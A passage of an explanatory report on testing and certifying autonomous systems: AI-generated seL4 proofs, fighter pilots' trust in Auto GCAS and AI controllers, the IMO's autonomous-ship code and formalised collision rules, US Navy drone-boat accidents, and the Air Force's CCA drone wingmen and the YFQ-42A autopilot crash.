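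### Proofs written by AI

Few developers collect evidence like that for seL4. In the survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, only 11% of respondents verified security at all. One reason is that experts have traditionally written such proofs by hand, which is expensive. The seL4 proofs are roughly 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C, and people have to maintain them as the kernel changes.

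Language models can now do part of this work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a small model on about 200,000 explained steps from existing seL4 proofs. The model then proved 341 (51.67%) of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were not in its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, from the much larger GPT-4, though on a different selection of 340 theorems. The new model is small enough to run on a company's own computers, which is useful for military software that can't be sent outside the company.

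The model had advantages it wouldn't have on a new project. People had already broken the overall proof into theorems of manageable size, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the definitions and earlier results relevant to each one. But the model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects, so its ability wasn't limited to proofs about one kernel.

A wrong attempt at a proof wastes time but doesn't make the kernel less safe, because a separate program called Isabelle checks every step and rejects faulty proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that also uses Isabelle during the search to run each proposed step, while other tools discard steps that lead to a dead end. This checking is a big advantage over AI-written code without proofs, where a plausible mistake can go unnoticed.

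AI agents have also written programs and proofs together. Daniel Vaughan's *Prover Is the Judge* (2026) summarises a project in which agents produced security software while a person set the direction and reviewed the specifications but wrote no code or proofs. The agents kept revising until a proof checker accepted the result, and the software then had to pass tests against published examples and existing products. Switching to another company's model partway through made little difference to the quality. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, one of the companies in the HACMS team, found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager".

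The seL4 Foundation reports that its kernel's security proofs are now complete for 64-bit ARM processors. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of the seL4 kernel with mission software for autonomous aircraft. The software runs on those processors and handles autonomous behaviours, avoidance and commands to the autopilot.

As proofs become easier to produce, people will still have to decide what to prove. A proof checker can confirm that a geofence keeps the reported position inside a boundary, whoever wrote the proof, but it can't determine that the specification should have required a second source of position. An AI that writes both the code and the proof could therefore fully satisfy a specification that lacks this requirement.

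## Fighter pilots and the measurement of trust

A safe and secure system can still fail because its operators switch it off or stop noticing its mistakes. Some of the most detailed evidence on both problems comes from fighter pilots. Researchers followed F-16 pilots for three years as they adjusted to an automatic safety system. Flight experiments linked to ACE, the DARPA programme behind the X-62A dogfights, measured how much pilots relied on an AI controller.

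### Auto GCAS and the F-16 pilots

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, for example because its pilot has passed out in a hard turn. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Hobbs and Li describe it as runtime assurance in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. The Air Force introduced it in autumn 2014, and by 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

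According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, development of the system began in 1983 or earlier, and pilots fiercely resisted it. The presentation also links reluctance to use automation with a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen.

The engineers took the resistance into account. They ranked the system's requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main purpose last. Auto GCAS acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it rarely interrupts deliberate low flying. They had good reason to be careful, because one pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

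*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the field study, which sampled about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

| Year | Surveys | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
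| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high among all groups | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. The turning point came in the second year, when a video circulated of the system saving a student pilot. Pilots also got used to its automatic recovery by triggering it themselves in training. Chevrons on the display showed when a recovery was approaching, which made the system more predictable.

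Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, concluded from the first year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. They also found that a display cue, the chevrons, could change how pilots flew. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets) in training and operations. Pilots who treat a warning as a guide to how low they can go may use up some of the safety margin it was meant to protect.

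The rise in trust is plausible, but the study can't show exactly what caused it, because the saves, the new training and the pilots' growing experience all came at about the same time. The number of survey responses also fell by nearly half, and the pilots who answered in the third year may have differed from those who answered in the first. The video is persuasive evidence that Auto GCAS can work, but it doesn't show how often the system fails.

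Auto GCAS is also easy to rely on correctly. A pilot mostly has to leave it switched on, because it acts only in the last seconds before a crash. An AI that flies a whole dogfight makes decisions continuously, so a supervising pilot has to recognise which are wrong.

### When reliance matches reliability

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) adopts a definition that compares the system's chance of succeeding at a task, the person's chance of succeeding without it, and the person's estimate of the system's chance. A person overtrusts the system if they think it is more likely to succeed than they are when it is actually less likely, and undertrusts it in the reverse case.

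Suppose a pilot would win 60% of dogfights and believes the AI would win 65%. The pilot is right to let the AI fly against familiar tactics, where it wins 70%, but the same belief is overtrust against unfamiliar tactics, where it wins only 40%. The pilot needs to know when the AI is reliable as well as how reliable it is on average.

A high rate of agreement between an operator and a system can hide this problem. Suppose the system makes 100 decisions, 90 of them right, and the operator accepts or rejects each one.

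| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Operator rejects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The operator catches only two of the system's ten errors, although their 96% agreement rate looks like a sign of a good working relationship. If rejecting a decision always reverses the outcome, the operator fixes two mistakes and creates two new ones. The pair then gets 90 decisions right, as many as the system would alone.

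A second operator accepts 80 of the 90 right decisions and only two of the ten wrong ones. Agreement drops to 82%, and this pair gets slightly fewer decisions right, at 88. But if a wrong decision could destroy a friendly aircraft, while rejecting a right one only wastes a few seconds, the second operator is much safer.

It also isn't enough for an operator's acceptance rate to match the system's reliability. If a system made 100 decisions and 90 were right, an operator who rejected ten at random would accept 90% but catch only one of the ten errors on average. Testers therefore need to report separately how often operators accept right decisions and how often they accept wrong ones.

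### Measuring trust in a dogfight

ACE's researchers wanted to measure trust during flight, when pilots can't practically stop to fill in a questionnaire. In their method, described in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), the pilot commands a wider mission while the aircraft fights a partly automated dogfight, and an eye tracker on the helmet records where the pilot looks. A pilot who doesn't trust the automation will keep looking away from the mission to check the dogfight.

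*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a similar method in real flight, funded by the Air Force Test Pilot School. The experiment used nine combat scenarios and nine pilots, who each had a mission management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded when the pilots disconnected the agent, how often they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload. They compared these measures with conventional questionnaires and concluded that the measures could indicate trust in real time.

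Highland and colleagues could not yet say whether any pilot's trust was appropriate, excessive or too low. A pilot who rarely checked the agent might have judged it correctly or might have become complacent. To tell the difference, the researchers would also have needed to know how well the agent was flying at each moment.

SoarTech, which led the first phase of this work in ACE, planned to make that comparison next, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Its engineers built a virtual reality cockpit with a display that showed whether the aircraft was attacking or defending, how hard it was about to turn, and the AI's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found it useful to see whether the aircraft was attacking or defending. The estimated chance of winning was hard to calculate, and Taylor warns that it would be useful only if it were reliable.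 He adds that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which was partly funded by ACE, tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the AI agents only appeared to be in control. With the aid, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported a lighter workload and trusted the AI more. The better performance is encouraging, but the higher trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the AI deserved more trust than pilots were giving it.

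Javorsek also proposes a simpler measure, hours per disengagement, which resembles the miles per disengagement that companies report for driverless cars. Pilots disconnect an AI more often than they crash, so testers can collect useful data much sooner. He mentions an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to prove a driverless car as trustworthy as a human driver, and asks how many flying hours the Air Force has.

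This measure is weak because it depends on the pilot's alertness as well as the AI's quality. Suppose an AI makes 20 serious mistakes in 100 hours. An attentive pilot disconnects it all 20 times, for a score of five hours per disengagement. An inattentive pilot notices only four of the mistakes, and the same AI scores 25 hours.

### What each kind of measure misses

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, behaviour or physiological signals.

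| Measure | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Ratings of a system's dependability before or after a task | What people do under pressure |
| Behaviour | Overriding the system, accepting its advice, looking over to check it | Why people do it |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating | Whether stress comes from distrust or from the task |

What people report can differ widely from what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators performed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

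Aviators who said they generally trusted technology also rated this automation higher, but neither answer predicted how much they used it. They used the 70% and 90% versions about equally. When an on-screen message suggested switching the automation on, they were more likely to do so if their workload was high. An observer who saw only their behaviour could therefore have mistaken a response to high workload for trust.

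The study was too small to rule out a weak link between reported trust and behaviour, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. The study is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to approve a system based on what its users say about it. Ranes and colleagues left physiological signals out of the analysis because the available ones mainly reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A pilot's heart rate can rise in a dogfight for many reasons unrelated to trust.

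In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) combined all three kinds of measure. They work for the simulation company CAE USA, which paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, the drones' combined sensors assessed five possible targets, some of which were decoys. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet during the mission.

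Average trust was 3.82 in missions where the assessments were always right or started right, and 2.37 where they were always wrong or started wrong. First impressions seemed to last, since trust stayed high when the first three assessments were right and the last two wrong, and stayed low when the first three were wrong and the last two right. Part of that difference is reasonable, because the missions that started well had three right assessments and those that started badly had two. But an operator whose trust barely changes during a mission could keep relying on a drone after an enemy starts to deceive its sensors.

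The physiological results were much weaker. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and the researchers lost so much data that they could analyse only the pilots' heart rates. Heart rate differed significantly around the moments when the pilots learned whether a decision had been right, but the difference was less than a tenth of the normal variation. A drone couldn't detect its operator's loss of trust from a difference that small.

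When fighter pilots supervised groups of drones in a study described in PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, an unreliable drone also reduced their trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities did not prevent this. Lyons, who worked on the study, cautioned that it needs to be repeated in other settings.

### What the Department of Defense asks for

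In 2019, working groups from the US military, universities and industry reviewed how well testers could evaluate autonomous systems. They said the most important gap was arguably the inability to measure trust and system performance at the same time.

Testers can now collect data on trust and performance together. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues assessed crews' gunnery and their trust as a team during a 2020 live-fire exercise with armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. Highland and colleagues recorded signs of trust and task performance on the same flights, and Scielzo and Lin did so while controlling how accurate the drones' advice was. However, testers have no agreed way to judge from these data whether people trust a system the right amount.

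The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to examine several aspects of how people work with an autonomous system. They must evaluate:

- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance
- whether users have confidence in it and can interpret its decisions
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm

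The last item is the most useful for safety because it concerns whether people catch errors rather than how they feel. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. But it lists subjects to evaluate and sets no required scores, so two test teams could follow it and apply quite different standards.

It also excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. That leaves out agents that learn to fight by trial and error, like those in ACE, even though a pilot may find their actions especially hard to predict.

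The Department of Defense admitted in its 2025 guidebook that its models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook offers ways to measure personal trust in some cases but expects commanders to manage differences between individuals through education and training.

### Whether trust belongs in certification

Supporters of measuring trust argue that a system's safety depends on how people use it, so a test of the machine alone would miss the dangers of too little or too much trust. A pilot who distrusts Auto GCAS may switch it off, leaving the F-16 no better protected than one without it. Overtrust can be just as dangerous. The department gives the example of missile defence, where operators have so little time to respond that they may follow the system blindly, or refuse to trust it, instead of using their judgement.

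The case for certifying trustworthiness alone rests on how much trust varies between people. Hobbs and Li cite research linking trust to personality, culture and workload, so the same system might pass with one group of pilots and fail with another. A manufacturer could also raise trust scores with a more reassuring display, without fixing any faults. The department's guidebook quotes the more general rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

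*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) lists eight categories of qualities that an assessment of the system itself might cover: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ease of regulation and ethics. Assessors would choose the qualities that matter for a particular use and judge the system against suitable standards. Standards for some qualities, including adaptability, cooperation and fairness, are missing or immature, and Chance and colleagues suggest that expert groups representing the people affected should decide what to require.

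Their framework deliberately leaves out users' trust, although they accept that a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness can have serious consequences. But it can't leave people out completely, because usability includes whether users can achieve their goals with the system, and ease of regulation includes whether people can understand it.

Authorities can avoid much of the disagreement by testing what operators do instead of how much they trust the system. The FAA already has manufacturers check how airline pilots respond to warnings. When a safety argument relies on operators to catch an AI's errors, an authority could similarly check what share of those errors typical operators catch. If operators caught all of 60 planted errors, testers could use the 3/*n* rule to conclude with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than about 5%, provided that the errors and operators were representative.

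Even that result could be too optimistic. Operators who see a planted error every few minutes will stay alert, while those who have seen months of faultless work may miss the first real error. Testers could make planted errors rarer, but they would then need far more hours to collect 60 of them. The test is also useful only if someone is watching the system. When a vehicle operates for weeks without supervision, trust matters mainly when a commander decides whether to send it.

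## Crewless ships and naval drone boats

A crewless ship may be days away from the nearest person who could repair it or take the wheel. Most shipping rules were written when every ship had a crew, and some refer to human senses. The collision regulations, for instance, require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has now written a code for ships on which software or remote operators replace some or all of the crew.

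### The MASS Code

IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a period in which countries try it and report their experience. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

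The full text of IMO's code for autonomous ships is in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships but not warships or other government ships in non-commercial service. It can apply to a ship with people aboard if software or remote operators do work that the crew would otherwise do.

Each ship needs a safety certificate, and a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it controls. The country where the ship is registered (the flag state) can issue these certificates itself or delegate this to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society. Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them.

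To get a certificate, the applicant describes how and where the ship will operate, then assesses the risks and agrees a test plan with the flag state. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, system faults and the ship's fallback states, which are the predefined conditions it enters when it can no longer operate normally. The applicant may use simulation for some of the tests, but IMO states that it "should not replace full-scale testing". A provisional certificate allows the ship to operate in a set area for a set period while the tests continue. An update that could affect the compatibility, security or stability of any of the ship's software requires a new survey.

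Parts of the code address weaknesses like those of the Watchkeeper drone. Under the code, the risk assessment should cover events that affect several systems at once, such as the rain that blocked both of Watchkeeper's airspeed sensors. The ship should also record enough data to reconstruct its automated decisions, and protect that data in an accident.

IMO wants a human master to be responsible for the ship at all times, although the master can be ashore if nobody is aboard. The master should be able to intervene when necessary, and remote operators should always be ready to take over. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), by a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes the industry moving in the same direction, away from the idea of fully unmanned ships and towards supervised and remotely supported ones. But a master ashore can do nothing while the data link is down, so the ship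 depends on its fallback state. Stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy shipping lane, so IMO asks for fallback states that do not themselves create an intolerable risk.

The code's main weakness is that it sets no pass mark. The ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and the applicant and the flag state agree on how to judge that. This leaves room for new technology, but two flag states could accept quite different evidence. On collisions, IMO asks for timely action in accordance with the existing regulations but gives no distance or time, so a tester has to find those numbers elsewhere.

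### Turning seamanship into numbers

The collision regulations (COLREGs) date from 1972. They require crews to act "in ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship". Under these rules, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change". Crews may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, so a tester can't count every departure as a failure.

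*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls many of these provisions ambiguous and says that checking whether software applies them reliably is a major safety challenge. It also cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, so human crews are an imperfect benchmark.

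This is the general problem of specifying correct behaviour, and researchers address it by replacing the words with measurable conditions. *Staying on Spec* (2026) defines an encounter as head-on if the other vessel approaches from within 10 degrees either side of the bow, and as crossing if it approaches from the right. Both vessels turn right in a head-on encounter, but in a crossing, as *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) explains, the vessel with the other on its right gives way and the other "stands on", meaning it keeps its course and speed. A ship 9 degrees to the right of the bow would therefore have to turn, while a ship at 11 degrees would have to hold its course. COLREGs contain no such figure, and require a crew in doubt to treat the encounter as head-on.

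The duty to give way also needs a time limit. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) expresses it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. In simplified form, the rule is:

always (encounter lasts *t*ₚ → required turn within the next *t*ₘ, and later no collision course)

The first of these times, *t*ₚ, keeps the boat from reacting to a momentary encounter. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) uses a similar condition based on the vessel's reaction time. If an engineer sets *t*ₚ to one minute and *t*ₘ to two, the boat has to turn between one and three minutes after the encounter begins. A computer can then check the rule on any recorded or simulated voyage, but the engineer still has to judge whether two minutes is "ample time".

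### One crossing, two readings

Suppose a drone boat is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). A cargo ship is 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heading west at 16 knots. The ship is on the boat's right, so if there is a risk of collision, the boat has to give way.

Seen from the boat, the ship moves west at 16 knots and south at 12, a combined speed of √(16² + 12²) = 20 knots. If neither vessel turns, the closest point of approach is

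(4 × 16 − 4 × 12) / 20 = 0.8 nautical miles

and it comes after

(4 × 16 + 4 × 12) / 20² = 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes.

One tester defines a risk of collision as a predicted approach within 1 mile. Under this definition the boat must give way, naturally by turning right early to pass behind the ship. Another tester sets the limit at half a mile, which is still about 900 metres. Under this limit there is no risk, and the boat may carry on while the ship crosses a mile ahead.

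Over the first six minutes, the ship's bearing changes from 45 degrees to about 41, and COLREGs don't define whether that is "appreciable". They do require crews to assume a risk of collision when in doubt, which supports the first tester. But a boat that turned for every ship passing within a mile would zigzag through busy water, and each turn would change the situation for the vessels around it.

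The stricter limit also leaves more room for error. If the boat's sensors overestimated the ship's speed, and the ship was actually making 14 knots, the two would pass only 0.43 miles apart. The boat would then breach the second tester's limit even though its software had predicted a safe passage.

Another problem arises if the boat's software and the ship's crew assess the encounter differently. A crew that sees a risk will hold its course and wait for the boat to turn. If the software detects no risk, the boat won't turn, and the crew has to decide when to stop waiting.

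Testers also need to measure more than the final distance. The table assumes the boat instantly turns 30 degrees to the right and keeps its speed.

| When the boat turns | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.8 miles |
| Immediately | 1.9 miles |
| After 6 minutes | 1.5 miles |
| After 12 minutes | 1.1 miles |

Even the last turn satisfies the 1-mile limit, although by then the vessels are only 1.8 miles apart and the ship's crew may already have started evasive action. A time limit like the one in the formula would rule out such a late turn.

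The formal rules deal with two vessels at a time. If another ship approached from the left, the boat might have to hold its course for the second ship while turning to give way to the first. COLREGs largely leave such conflicts to "good seamanship", the term the tester was trying to replace.

Sea trials can't cover many of these cases. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 staged encounters without a mistake would only rule out failure rates above about 3%, and staging near-collisions with real ships is slow and dangerous. Simulation can supply far more encounters, but it only models the waves, radar echoes and human crews. The IMO's preference for both kinds of test is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

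### The US Navy's accidents of 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests off California had little to do with the finer points of COLREGs.

The first happened on 23 June 2025 in Channel Islands Harbor, while a support boat was towing a drone boat out. The drone's engine started, and the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command says a preliminary investigation indicated that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". The Systems Command halted the activity for a safety review and added safety procedures, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the signal.

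The second incident came in July, during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and that another hit its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The moving boat vaulted over the stalled boat's deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and riding up after it hit a wave.

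The Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters. The fullest explanation of the two accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed a mixture of causes.

| Kind of fault | What Reuters reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software failures in both accidents, including a glitch around the time of the July stall | What the glitch was |
| Human error | A contributing cause of both accidents | Who made which mistake |
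| Integration | Poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside | Which messages failed, and whether this started the engine in June |

Integration faults can occur even if each product passes its own tests. A boat's engine controller might correctly obey any valid start command, and the autonomy software might correctly send one when a mission begins. If neither detects that the boat is under tow, the engine could start and endanger the crew. A physical switch that cuts off the engine during towing would protect them regardless of what the software did, as long as someone remembered to use it.

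The July collision is harder to interpret. A stationary boat in open water should be one of the easier obstacles to avoid, but the public accounts do not show whether the second boat detected it or had its collision avoidance on. After the accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause was not a finding of fault, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

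Neither the Navy's statements nor the press reports identify the safety rules that governed the two tests. The department had general guidance on testing autonomous systems by then. The MASS Code did not yet exist and would not have applied to naval boats. Without knowing which rules applied, an outsider can't tell whether the testers broke them or followed rules that were too weak.

### Demonstrations and independent checks

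In April 2025, the Navy office that buys drone boats announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward". The demonstration may well have gone as described, but the accidents of the next three months showed that the software's success on that occasion established little about stalls, towing or boats from different makers operating together.

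In August 2026 the American shipbuilder HII completed a Defense Innovation Unit prototype programme with its small drone boat Watcher, according to Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026). This is a milestone because the customer was the military rather than HII itself. However, it is different from approval by a classification society, which would compare the boat with published rules, examine its risk assessment and survey it again after major changes. To treat the trial as evidence of safe navigation, a reader would need to know the number and type of encounters, what failures occurred, and how often a person intervened.

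Boats from both companies in the July collision have since done useful work. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) describes a rescue by a Saronic boat, and *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports the Navy's use of BlackSea's boat in July. Neither success shows whether engineers have corrected the faults of 2025.

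The Navy is meanwhile buying boats faster. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's April 2026 hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of autonomous systems, said companies now bring mature boats, demonstrate their performance and compete for orders. She said the Navy plans to buy about 30 medium-sized vessels in the first purchase. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told the same hearing that the fleet needed "a faster acquisition cycle than traditional prototyping and testing can provide". Buying finished boats lets the Navy test the actual product instead of a design. But companies may choose the conditions in which their boats perform best, unless the Navy adds faults and difficult traffic of its own.

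An independent investigation of a civilian accident exposed a problem that such demonstrations could easily miss. In August 2024 a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot drone boat that was collecting water samples for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The drone, worth $186,000, was beyond repair. The National Transportation Safety Board found that it had been hard to detect and poorly monitored, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026).

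Formal versions of COLREGs concern how a drone boat responds to the vessels it detects, but they don't establish that other crews will see the drone in time to respond. The board issued six recommendations in October 2026. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports the board's finding that no standard covers how visible such boats must be or how they should avoid collisions. The MASS Code would not have filled the gap, because the drone was a government research boat, not a cargo ship.

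## The US Air Force's drone wingmen and the decision to field them

In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two models of jet-powered combat drone into production, ten weeks after a prototype of one of them crashed. They belong to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. General Atomics, the maker of the MQ-9B, builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. The Y in each designation marks a prototype.

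| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | YFQ-42A flies for the first time |
| October 2025 | YFQ-44A flies for the first time |
| 6 April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes shortly after take-off |
| 21 May 2026 | General Atomics announces its return to flight |
| 17 June 2026 | Both companies receive production contracts |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fires a missile |
| November 2026 | A YFQ-42A fires a missile |
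| December 2026 | Both types due to take part in the exercise Emerald Flag |

DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that each of the two aircraft fired a missile at a digital target rather than a real aircraft. The Air Force wants more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade. Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) gives the longer-term goal as 500 or more by 2032.

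### The AI pilot and the autopilot

*USAF's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Host, 2026) explains that the Air Force buys the aircraft and their software separately so that it can upgrade them quickly. Flight autonomy handles basics such as keeping the aircraft stable and within its limits. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out a human operator's broad directions and sends the flight software the manoeuvres to fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) calls mission autonomy the "AI pilot".

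A standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines how mission autonomy connects to the rest of the aircraft. Because the government owns the standard, a company can write mission software for either drone without depending on the manufacturer's private interfaces.

Suppose a fighter pilot tells a drone wingman to guard the left flank. The mission software chooses a position 10 km to the left and sends the flight software a heading, speed and height. The flight software then calculates how far to move each control surface. If the mission software commands a turn that would overload the wings, the flight software should fly the tightest turn the wings can withstand.

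Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are developing mission software for the programme. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's software has flown several CCAs together and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Reports disagree on how many other suppliers want to compete. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) gives six, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* gives three.

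### What a swap leaves to retest

Separating the software should reduce the testing needed to approve a change of supplier. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends comprehensive testing for changes to critical modules, such as flight control, and limited testing for changes to the rest. Limited testing is enough only if engineers have isolated the critical code well enough that a fault elsewhere can't affect it.

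The department also warns that a modular design can hide growing dependencies between modules. Both drones fired the AIM-120, a missile that weighs roughly 160 kg, so releasing one changes the aircraft's weight and balance. Suppose the mission software signals each release to the autopilot. The old supplier's software did this immediately, but the new supplier's waits half a second to confirm that the missile is clear. If the interface sets no deadline, both products comply, but with the new one the autopilot flies for half a second using the wrong weight.

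The table shows how far evidence might carry over after different changes.

| Change | Evidence that probably still holds | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Mission software from a new supplier | Airframe strength; autopilot handling at each load | Message timing, response to new patterns of commands, the operator's controls, performance of the mission |
| New autopilot version | Airframe strength | Handling and limits at every load, and whether the mission software gets the response it expects |
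| New type of missile | Basic navigation | Weight and balance, safe release, all weapon commands |
| New mode of operation | Tests of unchanged modes | Behaviour in the new mode, and every way into and out of it |

A choice of suppliers also lets testers use differential testing, one of the methods listed in the Department of Defense's 2024 test manual. Testers give similar programs the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a possible fault. With A-GRA, they could run two suppliers' mission software through the same simulated battle and examine each point where the two chose differently. They would still miss any mistake that both suppliers had made.

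### The crash of 6 April

A YFQ-42A crashed near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a joint review with the Air Force traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity". The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes before test flights resumed.

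The reported fault was therefore in the flight software, and even a better AI pilot would have had to fly the aircraft through the faulty autopilot.

In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, Trimble (2026) cites the company's president, David Alexander, as saying that General Atomics has about 9.3 million flight hours on its standard autopilot, which it tuned for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A uses a new autopilot designed for fighter-like turns, and by June it had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 14 flights.

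Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. This kind of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft in reverse, calculating the control movements that should produce a desired motion. The calculation depends on the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it would balance.

Take an imaginary 3,000 kg drone in level flight. Its wings produce about 29,400 newtons of lift. If the centre of gravity is 10 cm further back than the autopilot calculates, the lift has an unexpected nose-up turning effect of

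29,400 × 0.1 = 2,940 newton-metres

If the drone's resistance to pitching (its moment of inertia) is 10,000 kg m², the nose starts to accelerate upwards at 0.29 radians, or about 17 degrees, per second per second. Without correction, it would rise by more than 8 degrees in the first second. The autopilot would normally sense the movement and correct it, but just after take-off the drone has little height or spare speed with which to recover.

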